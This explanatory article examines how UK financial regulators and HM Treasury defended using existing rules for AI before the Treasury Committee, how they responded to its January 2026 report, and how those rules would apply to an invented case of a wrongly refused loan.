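# How UK financial regulators defended their approach to AI before the Treasury Committee, and how they answered its January 2026 report

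## The inquiry, the three authorities and the January 2026 report

Banks, insurers and investment firms in the United Kingdom use artificial intelligence (AI) to check customers' identities, look for fraud, process insurance claims, help decide who gets a loan and, in some markets, trade. About 75% of financial firms were using AI in 2024, according to a survey by the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority. The UK had no financial regulation specific to AI. In 2025 the two regulators and the finance ministry, HM Treasury, told Parliament that the UK did not need any yet because existing rules already covered firms' use of AI. In January 2026 the Treasury Committee, a committee of MPs, concluded that the three bodies were doing too little and made three recommendations.

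A bank's chatbot or an insurer's pricing model therefore came under the general rulebook. The authorities describe that rulebook as technology-neutral (their witnesses usually said "technology agnostic"), meaning the same rules apply whatever technology a firm uses. They also describe it as outcomes-based, because the rules set the result a firm must achieve and leave the method to the firm. Two parts of the rulebook are central to the argument. The Consumer Duty requires firms to act to deliver good outcomes for retail customers. The Senior Managers and Certification Regime (the senior managers regime) makes named individuals accountable for areas of a firm's business, including any AI used there.

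### The Treasury Committee

The Treasury Committee, chaired by Dame Meg Hillier, is the House of Commons select committee that scrutinises the Treasury, the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority. Select committees are cross-party groups of MPs or peers, and the Institute for Government's *Select committees* ranks them among Parliament's main tools for holding government to account. A departmental committee like this one has up to 11 members, who choose their own inquiries, gather written and oral evidence and report to the Commons. According to UK Parliament's *Select Committees*, the government then usually has 60 days to reply. A body outside government, such as the Bank of England, sends its own reply.

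The Committee can count on a reply to its recommendations, but neither ministers nor regulators have to follow them. The Nuffield Foundation's *House of Commons select committees influence policy by 'generating fear'* describes a study of seven departmental committees by University College London's Constitution Unit. The study found that governments implemented about a third of the recommendations that called for significant policy change. It also found that recommendations may not be the main source of a committee's influence. Ministers and officials increasingly consider in advance how a decision would look if a committee examined it, and some decisions change for that reason alone. This makes influence hard to trace, since an authority may reject a committee's criticism and still move faster because of it.

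### Who does what

The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) is responsible for consumer protection, market integrity and competition. It can write rules, publish guidance, supervise firms and take enforcement action. In the Treasury Committee's *Oral evidence* (2025) of 15 October, David Geale, one of the FCA's executive directors, said it regulates around 50,000 firms. The FCA also has a secondary objective to support growth and competitiveness. When Hillier asked its witnesses whether this pushed them towards a lighter touch on AI, they said it did not.

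Within the Bank of England, the UK's central bank, the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA) supervises the soundness of individual banks, insurers and large investment firms, while the Financial Policy Committee (FPC) looks for risks to the financial system as a whole. The FPC was created because the 2008 crisis had shown that watching banks one at a time was not enough, as the Bank of England's *Financial Policy Committee* recounts. A supervisor going firm by firm could miss the danger of many banks using similar AI trading models that all sell at the same moment, because each model might look sound on its own.

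The FPC has twelve voting members: the Governor, four deputy governors and one executive director of the Bank, the chief executive of the FCA, and five external members. A Treasury representative attends without a vote. The committee's formal powers are to give directions and make recommendations. *The contribution of the Financial Policy Committee to UK financial stability* (Bennett, Coppins and colleagues, 2024) describes these powers in detail.

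The FPC can give the PRA or the FCA a binding instruction, called a direction, but only over tools that the Treasury has prescribed and Parliament has approved. By September 2024 these were capital requirements for lending to particular sectors, limits on how far banks may fund themselves with debt, and limits on risky mortgage lending. Under section 9H of the Bank of England Act 1998, a direction may cover all firms or a class of firms, but not a single named firm. It cannot require a regulator to exceed its powers, or set the means or the deadline for complying. None of the approved tools deals directly with how a firm uses AI, so the FPC would have to rely on recommendations for most of what worried the MPs.

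Recommendations can cover much more, but they are less binding. The FPC may make them to the FCA and the PRA about any of their functions, though again not about one named firm. Under section 9Q of the *Bank of England Act 1998*, it can attach a duty to "comply or explain", which requires the regulator to act as soon as reasonably practicable or tell the FPC in writing how far it has not done so and why. In June 2014, for instance, the FPC recommended that no more than 15% of a lender's new residential mortgages be at or above 4.5 times the borrower's income. The PRA responded with rules and the FCA with guidance.

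Section 9P of the same Act also allows the FPC to make recommendations to the Treasury, such as to bring a new activity within regulation, but the Treasury has no duty to comply or explain. The FPC made 24 recommendations of all kinds between 2013 and September 2024. It had made none on AI by October 2025, when Jonathan Hall, an external member, told MPs that the FPC did not yet see a systemic risk in the AI that firms had adopted.

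HM Treasury prepares financial legislation but does not supervise firms. Each year it sends the FPC a letter setting out the government's economic policy and making recommendations, which the FPC must either follow or give reasons for declining. The Treasury also decides which suppliers to designate as critical third parties, meaning companies whose failure could threaten financial stability. Designation places them under the regulators' oversight. The obvious candidates are the few large technology companies that rent computing power and AI models to banks. Tom Mutton, a director at the Bank, told the Committee that the regulators can provide information but that the decision belongs to the Treasury. By 4 November 2025 the Treasury had not designated any companies.

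Lucy Rigby, then Economic Secretary to the Treasury, was the minister in charge of this work. In the Treasury Committee's *Oral evidence* (2025) of 4 November, John Glen, a Conservative member of the Committee and a former minister, asked her whether the Treasury, the FCA and the PRA had any meaningful differences over AI. Rigby said that they did not, and that all of them thought the current framework effective. It is therefore fair to treat the FCA, the Bank and the Treasury as making one defence, and to call them "the authorities" when they do. However, they hold different powers, and each recommendation was addressed to a different combination of the three.

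### The inquiry

The Committee launched its inquiry on 3 February 2025. It received 84 written submissions and held four hearings, which covered 280 numbered questions.

The Treasury Committee's *Oral evidence* (2025) of 7 May begins with three trade bodies: UK Finance, the Association of British Insurers and the Association for Financial Markets in Europe. Hillier later summed up what financial institutions had told the MPs as "Nothing to see here", but acknowledged that this might be a caricature.

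Three academics followed on 24 June. The Treasury Committee's *Oral evidence* (2025) for that day names them as Sandra Wachter of Oxford, who works on technology and regulation, Galina Andreeva of Edinburgh, who studies credit, and Neil Lawrence of Cambridge, who works on machine learning. Wachter said that even the people who build AI systems do not fully know what goes on inside them, and John Grady, a Labour MP, put this to the regulators in the autumn. The problem is usually called a lack of explainability, which means how far people can state why a model produced a given output.

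The Committee also wrote to AI providers on 17 September and published their answers on 9 October, according to its list of the inquiry's publications, *AI in financial services* (2025). Hillier wrote to the Economic Secretary on 20 October, and again on 4 November after a first reply. This correspondence dealt partly with critical third parties. It had some urgency because an outage at Amazon Web Services had cut customers off from one of the banks.

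The regulators appeared on 15 October. Jessica Rusu, Chief Data, Information and Intelligence Officer, and David Geale, Executive Director of Payments and Digital Finance, represented the FCA. Tom Mutton, Director of Central Bank Digital Currency, spoke for the Bank of England. Jonathan Hall appeared as an external member of the FPC, and Hillier introduced him as independent of the Bank's staff. None of the four held a post at the PRA, which supervises the banks and insurers whose use of AI was under discussion.

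The Treasury gave evidence on 4 November, at the last hearing. Rigby, who had sat on the Committee before becoming a minister, brought two officials: James Fairburn, Deputy Director for Financial Stability Strategy and Analysis, and Catherine McCloskey, Deputy Director for Financial Services Strategy.

The Committee heard about harms to customers and to the financial system. Lenders and insurers might use increasingly detailed data to turn away people they consider unprofitable, and might be unable to explain why. People were asking general-purpose chatbots for financial advice that a firm would need FCA authorisation to give. Criminals could use AI for fraud and cyber-attacks. Trading programs might all react to a shock in the same way and make it worse, and an outage at one of a few American technology companies could disrupt many banks at once.

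### What the report concluded and asked for

The Treasury Committee published *Artificial intelligence in financial services* (2026) on 20 January 2026 as House of Commons paper HC 684. Its main conclusion was that the Bank of England, the FCA and the Treasury had taken a "wait-and-see" approach, which exposed consumers and the financial system to potentially serious harm. Risks were growing as firms used more AI, and the authorities were "not doing enough to manage" them, according to words quoted that day in *Financial services exposed to 'serious harm' from AI risks* (Jones, 2026).

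The charge had some basis in the minister's own evidence. Grady had asked Rigby whether the regulators' approach was to monitor AI for now and step in if something went wrong. Rigby accepted the description and defended the approach.

The report made three recommendations.

The FCA should publish comprehensive and practical guidance for firms by the end of 2026. It should explain how existing consumer protection rules apply to firms' use of AI, and what accountability and level of assurance the senior managers regime expects of senior managers where AI causes harm.

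The Committee recommended that the Bank of England and the FCA "must conduct AI-specific stress testing" to make firms better prepared for market shocks triggered by AI. A stress test assesses how firms or markets would cope with a specified severe shock, such as a sudden fall in share prices. It is more demanding than scenario analysis, which explores possible futures and their effects without necessarily testing individual firms against them. The recommendation, as reproduced in Sarah Breeden's *Response to TSC inquiry report on AI in financial services* (2026), sets no deadline.

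The Committee said the Treasury "must designate the major AI and cloud providers as critical third parties" by the end of 2026. Cloud providers rent out computing power and storage over the internet. The Committee could not see why the Treasury had been "so slow" to use its powers more than a year after the regime began. It asked the FPC to monitor progress and, if necessary, use its power to make recommendations to the Treasury.

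All three recommendations rely on powers the authorities already had. The FCA can issue guidance at any time, the Bank and the FCA can run tests, and the Treasury can designate suppliers under a law already in force. The Committee did not ask for an AI statute for finance or a new regulator. The dispute is therefore narrower than the phrase "serious harm" might suggest. The MPs wanted the authorities to use the existing framework sooner and more specifically, so the authorities could not answer them just by repeating that the framework was sound.

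The backstop on designation is limited, because the Treasury could disregard a recommendation from the FPC as freely as one from the Committee, with no duty to comply or explain. A formal recommendation from the FPC, which is responsible for financial stability, would probably be more awkward for a minister to ignore than one from MPs, but the pressure would still be political.

On the usual 60-day timetable, the government's reply was due around 21 March 2026. On 16 March the Bank wrote to the Committee about its own response, which Breeden, the Bank's Deputy Governor for Financial Stability, signed on 1 April. The Treasury Committee published that response with the replies from the FCA and the Treasury on 16 April, 86 days after the report, as *AI in financial services* (HC 1791, 2026). The inquiry closed on 30 April. On 25 June Hillier wrote to the Bank's Governor, Andrew Bailey, about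 cybersecurity and the most advanced AI models. Bailey replied on 9 July in *Letter from the Governor to Dame Meg Hillier* (2026).

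## The argument that no new rules for AI were needed

The authorities first argued that the UK did not need new rules for AI. Their witnesses said that AI mostly worsens risks firms already manage, and that detailed rules about a fast-moving technology soon go out of date. They also said that under general rules, firms know what regulators expect whatever tool they use, and that a rule written too early might have kept AI out of lending decisions in which it has since helped customers.

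### Old risks made worse

David Geale of the FCA told the Treasury Committee on 15 October 2025 that in many cases "the risk already exists and AI perhaps exacerbates it". He gave the example of dependence on outside suppliers. Firms relied on them for important services long before buying AI from them, and the FCA already had tools for dealing with that. On this view, a rule against a familiar harm should work whether or not AI causes it. Jonathan Hall of the FPC was less sure that the risks were familiar. For him, the big question was whether AI had brought something really new or had only developed current risks.

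The academics who appeared before the Treasury Committee on 24 June 2025 disagreed on this. Galina Andreeva's view was closest to Geale's. She thought AI amplified old risks, but she saw "nothing fundamentally different". Lenders had used predictive AI for decades, and banks had used neural networks against fraud in the 1990s. Banks also had independent teams that challenged their credit models and tested them against simulated shocks, and Andreeva thought firms could test AI agents (programs that carry out tasks with little supervision) in a similar way.

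Sandra Wachter only partly agreed. Bias and poor explainability occur both in older predictive models and in generative AI, which produces text and other content. But bias in a chatbot's answers looks different from bias in who gets a loan, so firms need different methods to detect it. Wachter thought that hallucination, when a model produces a false but plausible statement, might be an entirely new risk, and said that the law does little to require truthfulness. But a new kind of error does not always mean there is a gap in the law, because a financial firm that misleads a customer can still break existing rules.

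Neil Lawrence focused on speed. A person talking conveys about 2,000 bits of information a minute, while one machine can send another 600 billion. He recalled the "flash crash" of 2010, when by his figures American markets lost $1 trillion in 26 minutes, and said that a system can behave unpredictably even when people understand each of its components. This does not contradict Geale, since market crashes are an old risk, but at that speed a supervisor could have the right rule and still be too late to apply it.

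### Rules that go out of date

In *Harnessing AI and technology to deliver the FCA's 2025 strategic priorities* (2025), a speech of 1 July, Jessica Rusu of the FCA asked how it could "possibly write rules that keep up" with AI. In October she told MPs that if the FCA had written a rule, it would already be thinking about changing it, because the models look different by the time firms use them. Geale added that regulators who become too prescriptive miss things, presumably because a rule about one technique does not cover the next one.

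Hillier called the point fair and said that primary legislation takes a very long time to change. The argument is strongest against such legislation, weaker against the FCA's own rules, which the regulator can amend without an Act of Parliament, and weaker still against guidance.

The argument that technology moves too fast for rules also supports outcomes-based regulation better than it supports technology neutrality, although the witnesses usually defended the two together. A rule can be specific to AI and still let firms choose how to comply. For example, a lender using Wachter's "counterfactual explanations" tells a rejected applicant what would have changed the decision, such as earning £50,000 instead of £40,000. Rachel Blake, a Labour MP, asked about requiring such explanations, and Wachter said that they would definitely help. This requirement would apply only to automated decisions,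 yet it would not go out of date when lenders changed their models. Andreeva did not want to prescribe any single measure, and suggested that firms using AI should have a general legal duty of due diligence, which would not go out of date either.

### Expectations that stay the same

Hall gave the most careful defence of neutrality. He said that while so much about AI is uncertain, firms and their customers benefit from knowing that expectations will not change when a firm brings in a new tool. But he added that technology agnostic is "not technology blind", and that the FPC still has to ask whether AI is changing the shocks that banks and markets might face. He also said the approach was not "hard-coded", and that the FPC would consider changing it if something specific to AI called for that.

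A neutral rule can also be stricter for one use of AI than for another. Hall said that a firm needs to understand a model almost fully when the risk is material and much less when it is small, and that AI is far less risky as a research assistant than as a trading agent. Tom Mutton of the Bank compared this with how supervisors already treat trading. They cannot check every position a bank's traders hold, so they check the framework of controls around them. The Bank was still working out how to extend that method to AI.

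Some evidence suggested that firms were unsure what regulators expected. Rusu reported in July that the FCA had received 70 responses to its plans for AI Live Testing, a service in which firms try out AI systems with the regulator's support. Some respondents feared that ambiguous governance frameworks would stop firms from innovating. Lawrence described insurers who felt caught between the data protection regulator, which was telling them not to use personal data in marketing, and the competition regulator, which was telling them to make sure that vulnerable customers saw the products meant for them.

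Andreeva raised a harder problem, which is that firms can be unsure how to meet a rule even when it stays the same for years. Lenders must treat people fairly, but there are more than 20 ways of measuring fairness, such as whether a lender accepts equal proportions of men and women for loans. "Everyone is confused in this space", she said, and asked for clarity about what firms may do. The Committee's request for practical guidance grew out of this problem.

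### Credit decisions and the EU AI Act

Rusu gave MPs one example of a rule that she argued the UK was better off without. She said that other jurisdictions had identified high-risk uses of AI, potentially including credit, and that a regulator might have decided to allow no AI in credit decisions. But the FCA had since seen "many compelling examples" of customers who did better because a lender used it. Later in the hearing she explained that a lender with limited data may turn down someone who lives in a postcode with a high crime rate, whereas a lender with more data can see that the same person has a well-paid job. She accepted that more data could also exclude some people.

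The EU's Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024 also sorts uses of AI by risk, though she did not name the EU. Annex III of the Act classes AI that evaluates a person's creditworthiness or sets a credit score as high-risk, except when it is used to detect financial fraud. AI used to assess risk and set prices in life and health insurance is also classed as high-risk.

The Act lets companies sell high-risk systems, and banks use them, if they meet requirements on such things as risk management, data quality, record-keeping and human oversight. It has a separate list of banned practices, which does not include ordinary credit scoring. Wachter complained to the MPs that the regime is too weak. Companies carry out most of the risk assessments themselves before a system goes on the market, and financial trading and wealth management are not in the high-risk category.

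The ban that Rusu imagined would have blocked the better outcomes she described, but the EU did not impose that ban, so her example proves less than it seems to. An accurate comparison depends on whether the cost of complying with the EU's requirements deters lenders from using AI that would help borrowers, and whether the protection is worth that cost. Rusu did not address either question in her answer.

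In November 2025, a month after the hearing, the European Commission gave the FCA a better example. It proposed postponing the high-risk requirements, which were due to apply from August 2026, because the technical standards that companies needed in order to comply were not ready. This supports the worry about legislating early, although the problem arose in preparing to apply the rules, before lenders had to follow them.

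### "Enough regulatory bite"

Even if all four reasons are sound, they show only that prescriptive rules for AI are risky, not that the existing rules are sufficient.

Rusu made the plainest claim that existing rules were enough, in a line the Committee quoted in its January 2026 report. She said the FCA believed that the senior managers regime and the Consumer Duty gave it "enough regulatory bite" not to need new rules for AI. She was speaking not to the MPs but to financial technology companies, in *AI for growth* (2025), a speech at the Innovate Finance Global Summit on 29 April 2025, and the occasion explains some of her confidence. She was there to launch AI Live Testing and to persuade firms to use AI more. She said that most of them were using it internally and not in ways that would directly benefit consumers, and that senior technology staff kept asking her whether they were allowed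 to go further. She told them they were, and her remark about regulatory bite was a reassurance to that audience that no new AI rules were on the way.

In her July speech she called the absence of new rules a "competitive advantage", saying it let the FCA adapt quickly as technology and markets changed.

Rusu was more guarded before MPs. When Hillier asked whether she could foresee any need for government and Parliament to set limits, Rusu replied that she would not forecast "that we will never reach a place where we require regulation", and spoke of the need to be proactive about whatever technology came next. Her answer did not contradict the speeches, which were about what the FCA needed in 2025. But it left open a question that a firm that had heard only the speeches might have thought was settled.

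Rigby supported the FCA's position when she appeared before the Treasury Committee on 4 November 2025. She said existing regulation was principles-based, outcomes-based and flexible, and that it struck the right balance. She counted adopting AI too slowly among the risks. She also acknowledged that some in the industry wanted more specific guidance on particular uses. She denied any meaningful dispute between the Treasury, the FCA and the PRA, but added that some friction in future would not necessarily be unhealthy.

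That unanimity is weaker support than it sounds. When Grady asked Rigby whether the regulators had the powers and technical understanding they needed, she said they did and referred him to what the regulators had told the Committee. The Treasury may well have made its own assessment, but the minister's answer on this point relied mostly on the regulators' assessment of themselves.

### What the industry told the Bank

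In October 2022 the Bank and the FCA published a discussion paper, DP5/22, in which they set out how their rules applied to AI and asked how the framework might need to change. According to Breeden's reply to the Committee, many respondents saw no regulatory barriers to the safe and responsible adoption of AI. Respondents also suggested that regularly updated guidance or examples of best practice could help, since the technology was changing so fast. They wanted regulators to coordinate at home and abroad, and they were concerned about firms' growing use of third-party models and data.

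In late 2025 the Bank held three roundtables with PRA-regulated firms: one for challenger banks and larger UK-focused banks, one for global systemically important banks (those whose failure would threaten the world's financial system) and one for insurers. The Bank wanted to know what was holding firms back from using AI and how it could support responsible adoption, and it published a summary of the discussions in February 2026. Breeden reported that the industry supported the PRA's framework as it relates to AI. The discussions also pointed to a need for risk management to evolve as firms deploy more complex AI.

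This is decent evidence that the rules do not hinder firms' use of AI, but much weaker evidence on whether they protect anyone. A regulated firm has good reason to notice a rule that costs it money, but little reason to report a missing one. A bank asked about barriers to adoption would give the same answer whether the rules were too lax or just right. The 2022 paper is also old for this purpose, as it came out a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT.

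The Personal Finance Society, a professional body, also supported this argument. In CII's *PFS welcomes Treasury Select Committee's report on AI in financial services*, Matthew Connell, the society's director of policy, welcomed the MPs' report and shared their concern about the risks, but argued that good governance and processes could deal with them without AI-specific regulation. The society represents financial advisers, so this too is a view from within the industry.

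Wachter, an academic, had asked for a different kind of test, in which regulators would go through the current frameworks and look for harms that are new or that take a form the law is not prepared for. She thought creative interpretation of current laws might be enough, but said in June 2025 that the exercise "still needs to be done". Lawrence, another academic, said that he and others had been asking government for more than seven years to analyse which technologies existing regulation covers, where it has gaps and where regulators overlap. He called this "simple, boring work" that nobody seemed to be doing.

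Wachter praised the Artificial Intelligence (Regulation) Bill for this reason. This private member's bill, introduced in March 2025, would have created an AI authority to check whether existing regulation was still fit for purpose and to coordinate regulators. The 2022 discussion paper did some of this work for finance, but it was not the harm-by-harm review that Wachter had in mind. Without such a review, the claim that existing rules are enough remains an informed judgement.

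### The question of growth

MPs suspected that the government's economic priorities had influenced that judgement. Hillier reminded the October witnesses that the Prime Minister had talked of the UK moving fast "to win the global race" on AI, and asked whether they felt pressure to regulate with a light touch.

Rusu replied that the FCA had promised a balanced approach at the start of the year. Asked about tension between regulation and growth, she said that the FCA's aims on financial crime, consumer outcomes and market stability reinforced one another. She also said that its services for innovators had become popular. More than 132 firms had applied to the Supercharged Sandbox, where they can experiment with AI using data and computing power that the FCA arranges, and about 50 more had applied for AI Live Testing. These numbers show that firms want the FCA's help, but Hillier had asked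 about something else.

Geale answered "No". He said that almost every risk comes with an opportunity, and gave the example of financial advice, saying that if AI lets firms advise more people safely, that is good for growth and for those people.

Hall said that his mandate governed his behaviour and had not changed. He summed up the balance as "safe adoption and safe innovation". He said firms could move quickly with a back-office assistant, but should adopt AI more slowly and test it more where the stakes were high.

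The witnesses' denials do not settle the matter, because they could hardly have said anything else. Rigby told MPs that the Chancellor had made the growth priority clear in remit letters to the FCA, the PRA and the Bank, and that the safe adoption of AI was part of it. In speeches, Rusu presented the lack of new rules as a benefit to business as well as a sound way to regulate. But the regulators had been working from existing rules since at least the 2022 discussion paper, and Parliament did not give the FCA and the PRA their secondary objective on growth and competitiveness until 2023. The growth agenda seems more likely to have made an existing preference easier to hold than to have created one.

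### The position in 2026

None of the authorities abandoned the argument when they replied to the Committee in April 2026. The Treasury replied that existing rules already require firms to manage the risks of technology, including AI, according to the summary in Regulation Tomorrow's *TSC publishes regulator responses to its report on AI in financial services* (2026). Breeden wrote that the Bank was keeping under review both its technology-agnostic approach and whether "further action or guardrails" might be needed.

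The FCA's reasoning had shifted a little since October, when Geale argued that the old rules would do because AI mostly worsened familiar risks. In its reply, quoted in Computer Weekly's *Finance regulators to address AI risks*, the FCA called AI "unique in the foundational change it is driving at pace" and said that it had therefore "steered away from traditional methods of rules and guidance". The two arguments can be reconciled, since a technology may cause familiar harms unusually quickly. But the more exceptional the FCA considers AI to be, the harder it is to assume that rules written without AI in mind will cover it.

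The government took some steps towards legislation on AI, most of them outside the financial rulebook. It had announced a consultation on AI-specific legislation, led by the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. In November 2025 Rigby could not tell MPs when the consultation would begin, although Catherine McCloskey, one of her officials, said the Treasury was helping to prepare it. By April 2026 the government had also said it would bring AI chatbots within the Online Safety Act, a plan the FCA welcomed.

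The FCA launched the Mills Review, led by Sheldon Mills, in January 2026 to examine how AI would change retail financial services, and published the report on 6 July. According to Deloitte's *The future of AI regulation in UK financial services*, the review found that the technology-neutral, outcomes-based framework was a sound foundation but would come under increasing pressure as AI became more autonomous. Mills wrote in the FCA's *The Mills Review* that full autonomy "seems unlikely to sit well with the current regulatory framework". He argued that as firms and customers hand over more decisions to AI, the danger moves from harm within a single firm towards harm across the system. That weakens the claim that AI only worsens old risks, because the Consumer Duty and the senior managers regime both work by holding individual firms and their managers responsible.

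The FCA responded that its principles-based approach had been "critical" to keeping pace with change. In *Report issued by the Mills Review*, A&O Shearman expected the Consumer Duty and the senior managers regime to stay as they were, with some clarification of how they apply to autonomous AI. Within three to six months, the FCA was also to review its regulatory perimeter, which determines the activities that need its authorisation. The result was therefore due between early October 2026 and early January 2027.

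## How the existing rules apply to a firm's use of AI

In June 2026 the FCA repeated that it did not intend to write AI-specific rules and would supervise AI through frameworks such as the Consumer Duty and the senior managers regime, according to Buzzacott's *AI in asset management*. Larger banks must also meet the PRA's model risk management principles, issued in May 2023 as supervisory statement SS1/23. The Consumer Duty covers outcomes for customers, the senior managers regime sets out which individual is accountable for them, and SS1/23 covers how well the bank manages the risks from its models.

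An invented case shows how the three fit together. A large bank decides applications for personal loans with an AI model that it bought from a software developer. A woman with a steady job applies to borrow £8,000, which she would repay. A data supplier has mixed up her records with those of someone who had missed several payments, so the model scores her below the bank's cut-off. The bank turns her down within seconds, without any member of staff looking at the application.

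### The Consumer Duty

Since July 2023, the Duty has applied to products on sale. Principle 12 of the FCA's Handbook requires firms to deliver good outcomes. To do so, they must act in good faith, avoid causing foreseeable harm, and help customers pursue their financial objectives. More detailed rules cover product design, price and value, customer understanding and customer support. The FCA refers firms that use AI to these requirements, which it set out for them in its 2024 AI Update.

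A firm must also check the outcomes its customers get, including whether one group does worse than another, and fix any problems it finds. This obligation matters most for AI because it continues after the firm has approved and deployed a model.

The Duty does not guarantee anyone a good result. The FCA judges a firm by what a prudent firm in the same business would have done, so a single mistake is not necessarily a breach. The Duty also does not oblige a bank to lend, and Geale told the Treasury Committee in October 2025 that the regulator cannot force lenders to lend in particular areas. The FCA's detailed rules on consumer credit do little to help the woman in the example either. They require a lender to check that a borrower can afford the loan, which protects people from credit they cannot repay but not from a mistaken refusal.

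Her case therefore depends on the general duty, which covers applicants as well as existing customers. If the bank had tested the model, checked how the supplier matched records to people, and given refused applicants an easy way to ask for a review, it would probably have complied, even though it got her application wrong. If it had done none of this, or had ignored earlier complaints about mixed-up records, the harm would have been foreseeable and the FCA would have a case against it.

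Geale said supervisors would look at what the firm designed the product to do and for whom, what controls it had, and what came "out of the other end". He did not expect them to examine the individual model ("They are not coders"). He mentioned dedicated AI risk committees as an example of good practice. Rusu similarly described testing as comparing the data going into a model with the results coming out.

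For the refused loan, the FCA would probably ask the bank for its description of its target customers, the results of its pre-launch tests, its checks on the supplier's data, refusal rates for different groups, and the number of refusals that staff later reversed. The Financial Services and Markets Act 2000 allows the FCA to demand documents from the bank. The FCA can also require a report from an independent expert, usually at the bank's expense.

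Hillier asked what would happen if a rogue piece of data got into a model. Geale said he did not think the FCA would be able to spot it. The FCA would look for results that were "off base" and expect the firm to correct them and then trace the cause. That works when an error is large enough to change the figures noticeably. If the supplier had mixed up the records of 20 out of 10,000 applicants, the refusal rate would rise by at most 0.2 percentage points, and probably nobody would notice.

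Wrong refusals are also harder to detect than wrong approvals. Missed payments show a bank that it lent to someone who could not pay, but it gets no such evidence about people it refused. Geale said supervisors could also follow complaints and ombudsman cases, but people who are refused may assume the bank was right and not complain. Lenders can check for wrong refusals by having staff re-examine a sample, finding out how refused applicants fared with other lenders, or lending to a few people the model would reject. Looking at outcomes is a good way to supervise credit decisions only if the FCA insists on tests like these.

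If the FCA found a breach, it could make the bank fix its process and compensate customers, restrict its business, censure it publicly or fine it. Under the FCA's penalty policy, a fine on a firm usually starts from a percentage, up to 20%, of the revenue of the business at fault.

The applicant could not sue the bank for breaching the Duty, because the FCA decided not to give customers that right. She could complain to the bank and then, free of charge, to the Financial Ombudsman Service, which can order compensation. Data protection law would also let her contest a significant decision that the bank made entirely by machine and ask for a person to reconsider it. The Information Commissioner, not the FCA, enforces that right.

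### The senior managers regime

Geale told MPs that firms were adopting AI cautiously because "somebody is on the hook through the senior managers regime". Hillier suggested that those accountable would mainly be the chief executive and the chief risk officer. Geale agreed, but added that the head of the business unit could also be accountable.

A bank must give each senior manager a written statement of responsibilities, and the regulators approve senior managers before they start. DLA Piper's *FCA and PRA AI Update* sets out how the FCA thinks this applies to AI in larger firms. The manager who runs a business area is responsible for the AI used in it. The heads of operations and of risk are also responsible for technology systems, including AI. In the example, the head of retail lending would bear the most responsibility, but the chief operating officer and the chief risk officer might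 each share it.

To hold a manager liable under section 66A of the 2000 Act, the FCA has to show that the firm broke a regulatory requirement, that the manager was responsible for the activity concerned, and that the manager did not take the steps a person in that position could reasonably be expected to take to prevent or stop the breach. The PRA has a matching power. Parliament had originally intended to make senior bankers prove that they had acted reasonably, but dropped the idea in 2016.

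The law firm Addleshaw Goddard points out that conduct rules also require a senior manager to take reasonable steps to ensure that the business is controlled effectively and complies with regulation. Where the Consumer Duty applies, senior managers and other staff must act to deliver good outcomes for retail customers. A manager who breaks these rules can face a fine, a public censure or a ban from the industry.

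Whether a manager acted reasonably depends on what they knew or should have known, how far they could rely on others, and how they responded to warnings. In the loan case, the FCA would want to see who approved the model, what that person had asked the developer and the data supplier, which reports reached the head of retail lending, and how long it took to act on them.

A case from before the current wave of AI gives some idea of the standard. In 2018 TSB moved its customers onto a new computer platform built by a sister company, and many of them lost access to their accounts. In April 2023 the PRA fined Carlos Abarca, TSB's former chief information officer, £81,620. It found that he had not taken reasonable steps to ensure that TSB managed the supplier properly, and in particular had not obtained enough assurance that the supplier was ready. A bank executive who accepted an AI developer's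 word that its model worked could face much the same criticism.

"On the hook" is therefore a little too strong. If the bank had taken every step a prudent bank would and the model had still refused the wrong person, the bank would not have broken the Duty and no manager would be liable. The regime is meant to punish carelessness, not every bad outcome. This is fair to managers, but as models become harder to predict, more of the harm they cause may happen despite reasonable steps to prevent it.

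### The PRA's principles for models

SS1/23 comes closest to describing what a bank should do with an AI model. Its five principles took effect in May 2024 and define a model broadly enough to include most AI systems that turn data into a score or a decision. Breeden told the Committee that the principles are technology-agnostic but "deliberately included factors relevant to the use of AI models".

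A bank begins by listing its models and ranking them by importance and complexity. A model that is hard to interpret, or whose data may be biased, counts as more complex, and a higher rank brings closer scrutiny. The board then approves a framework for managing the risks from its models, and the bank names a senior manager who is accountable for it. Developers have to document each model's purpose, data, tests and limitations. People who did not build the model validate it and keep checking its performance. Where a model has known weaknesses, the bank has to contain them, for example by adjusting the model's results or restricting its use.

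The principles also cover models that a bank buys. The bank is expected to make sure that a supplier's model meets the standards it would apply to its own, even if the supplier will not reveal how the model works. In the example, the bank should have had its own validators test the credit model on its own applicants and checked whether the incoming data was accurate and matched to the right people.

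A supervisor can ask for the list of models, the reason for each one's rank, the validation reports and the bank's self-assessment against the principles. The PRA discussed several of these topics in October 2025 with chief risk officers from some of the largest firms it regulates. According to Breeden, it presented its thoughts on explainability, ranking AI models, validating them independently, and overfitting, where a model learns the quirks of its training data so closely that it does badly on new cases. The Bank of England said it would build on the principles in 2026.

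SS1/23 sets out expectations, not binding rules, so the PRA would not fine a bank simply for departing from it. The PRA can demand a plan to fix the problem, commission an expert review or require the bank to hold more capital. In a serious case, it could take enforcement action under its basic rules, which require a bank to manage its risks effectively.

The principles apply only to banks, building societies and large investment firms that have permission to use their own models to calculate how much capital they need. Smaller banks are mostly outside them, as are insurers and lenders that are not banks. They are also limited by the PRA's purpose, which is to keep banks sound. If a bank relies on a model and lends to too many people who default, it can fail, whereas if it refuses too many good customers, it mostly just loses some profit. A credit model at a large retail bank would rank high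 because the loan book depends on it, but the validators' first concern would probably be bad loans.

### The developer and the data supplier

A bank that buys an AI model cannot pass its responsibility on to the seller. Herrington Carmichael's *FCA Approach to AI* identifies two parts of the FCA's Handbook under which firms have to manage the risk of relying on other companies' AI. These are SYSC 8, on outsourcing, and SYSC 15A, on operational resilience, meaning a firm's ability to keep important services going through disruption.

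None of this binds the developer, because selling software to a bank does not require FCA authorisation. In a formal investigation, the FCA could compel the developer to hand over documents but could not fine it for building a poor model. The bank could sue the developer if their contract allowed it. The developer's position would change if the Treasury designated it as a critical third party, but that regime is meant to protect financial stability rather than individual applicants.

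Whether a data supplier needs FCA authorisation depends on what it sells. A credit reference agency, which keeps records of people's borrowing and repayments, needs authorisation, so the FCA could pursue it directly. A company that sells marketing profiles or data on people's online behaviour generally does not.

If the false record came from a credit reference agency, the Consumer Credit Act 1974 requires the bank that refused the woman's loan to tell her which agency it relied on, and she can have the record corrected. If the record came from another kind of supplier, she would have to use her rights under data protection law, and might not know which company to approach.

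### The enforcement record

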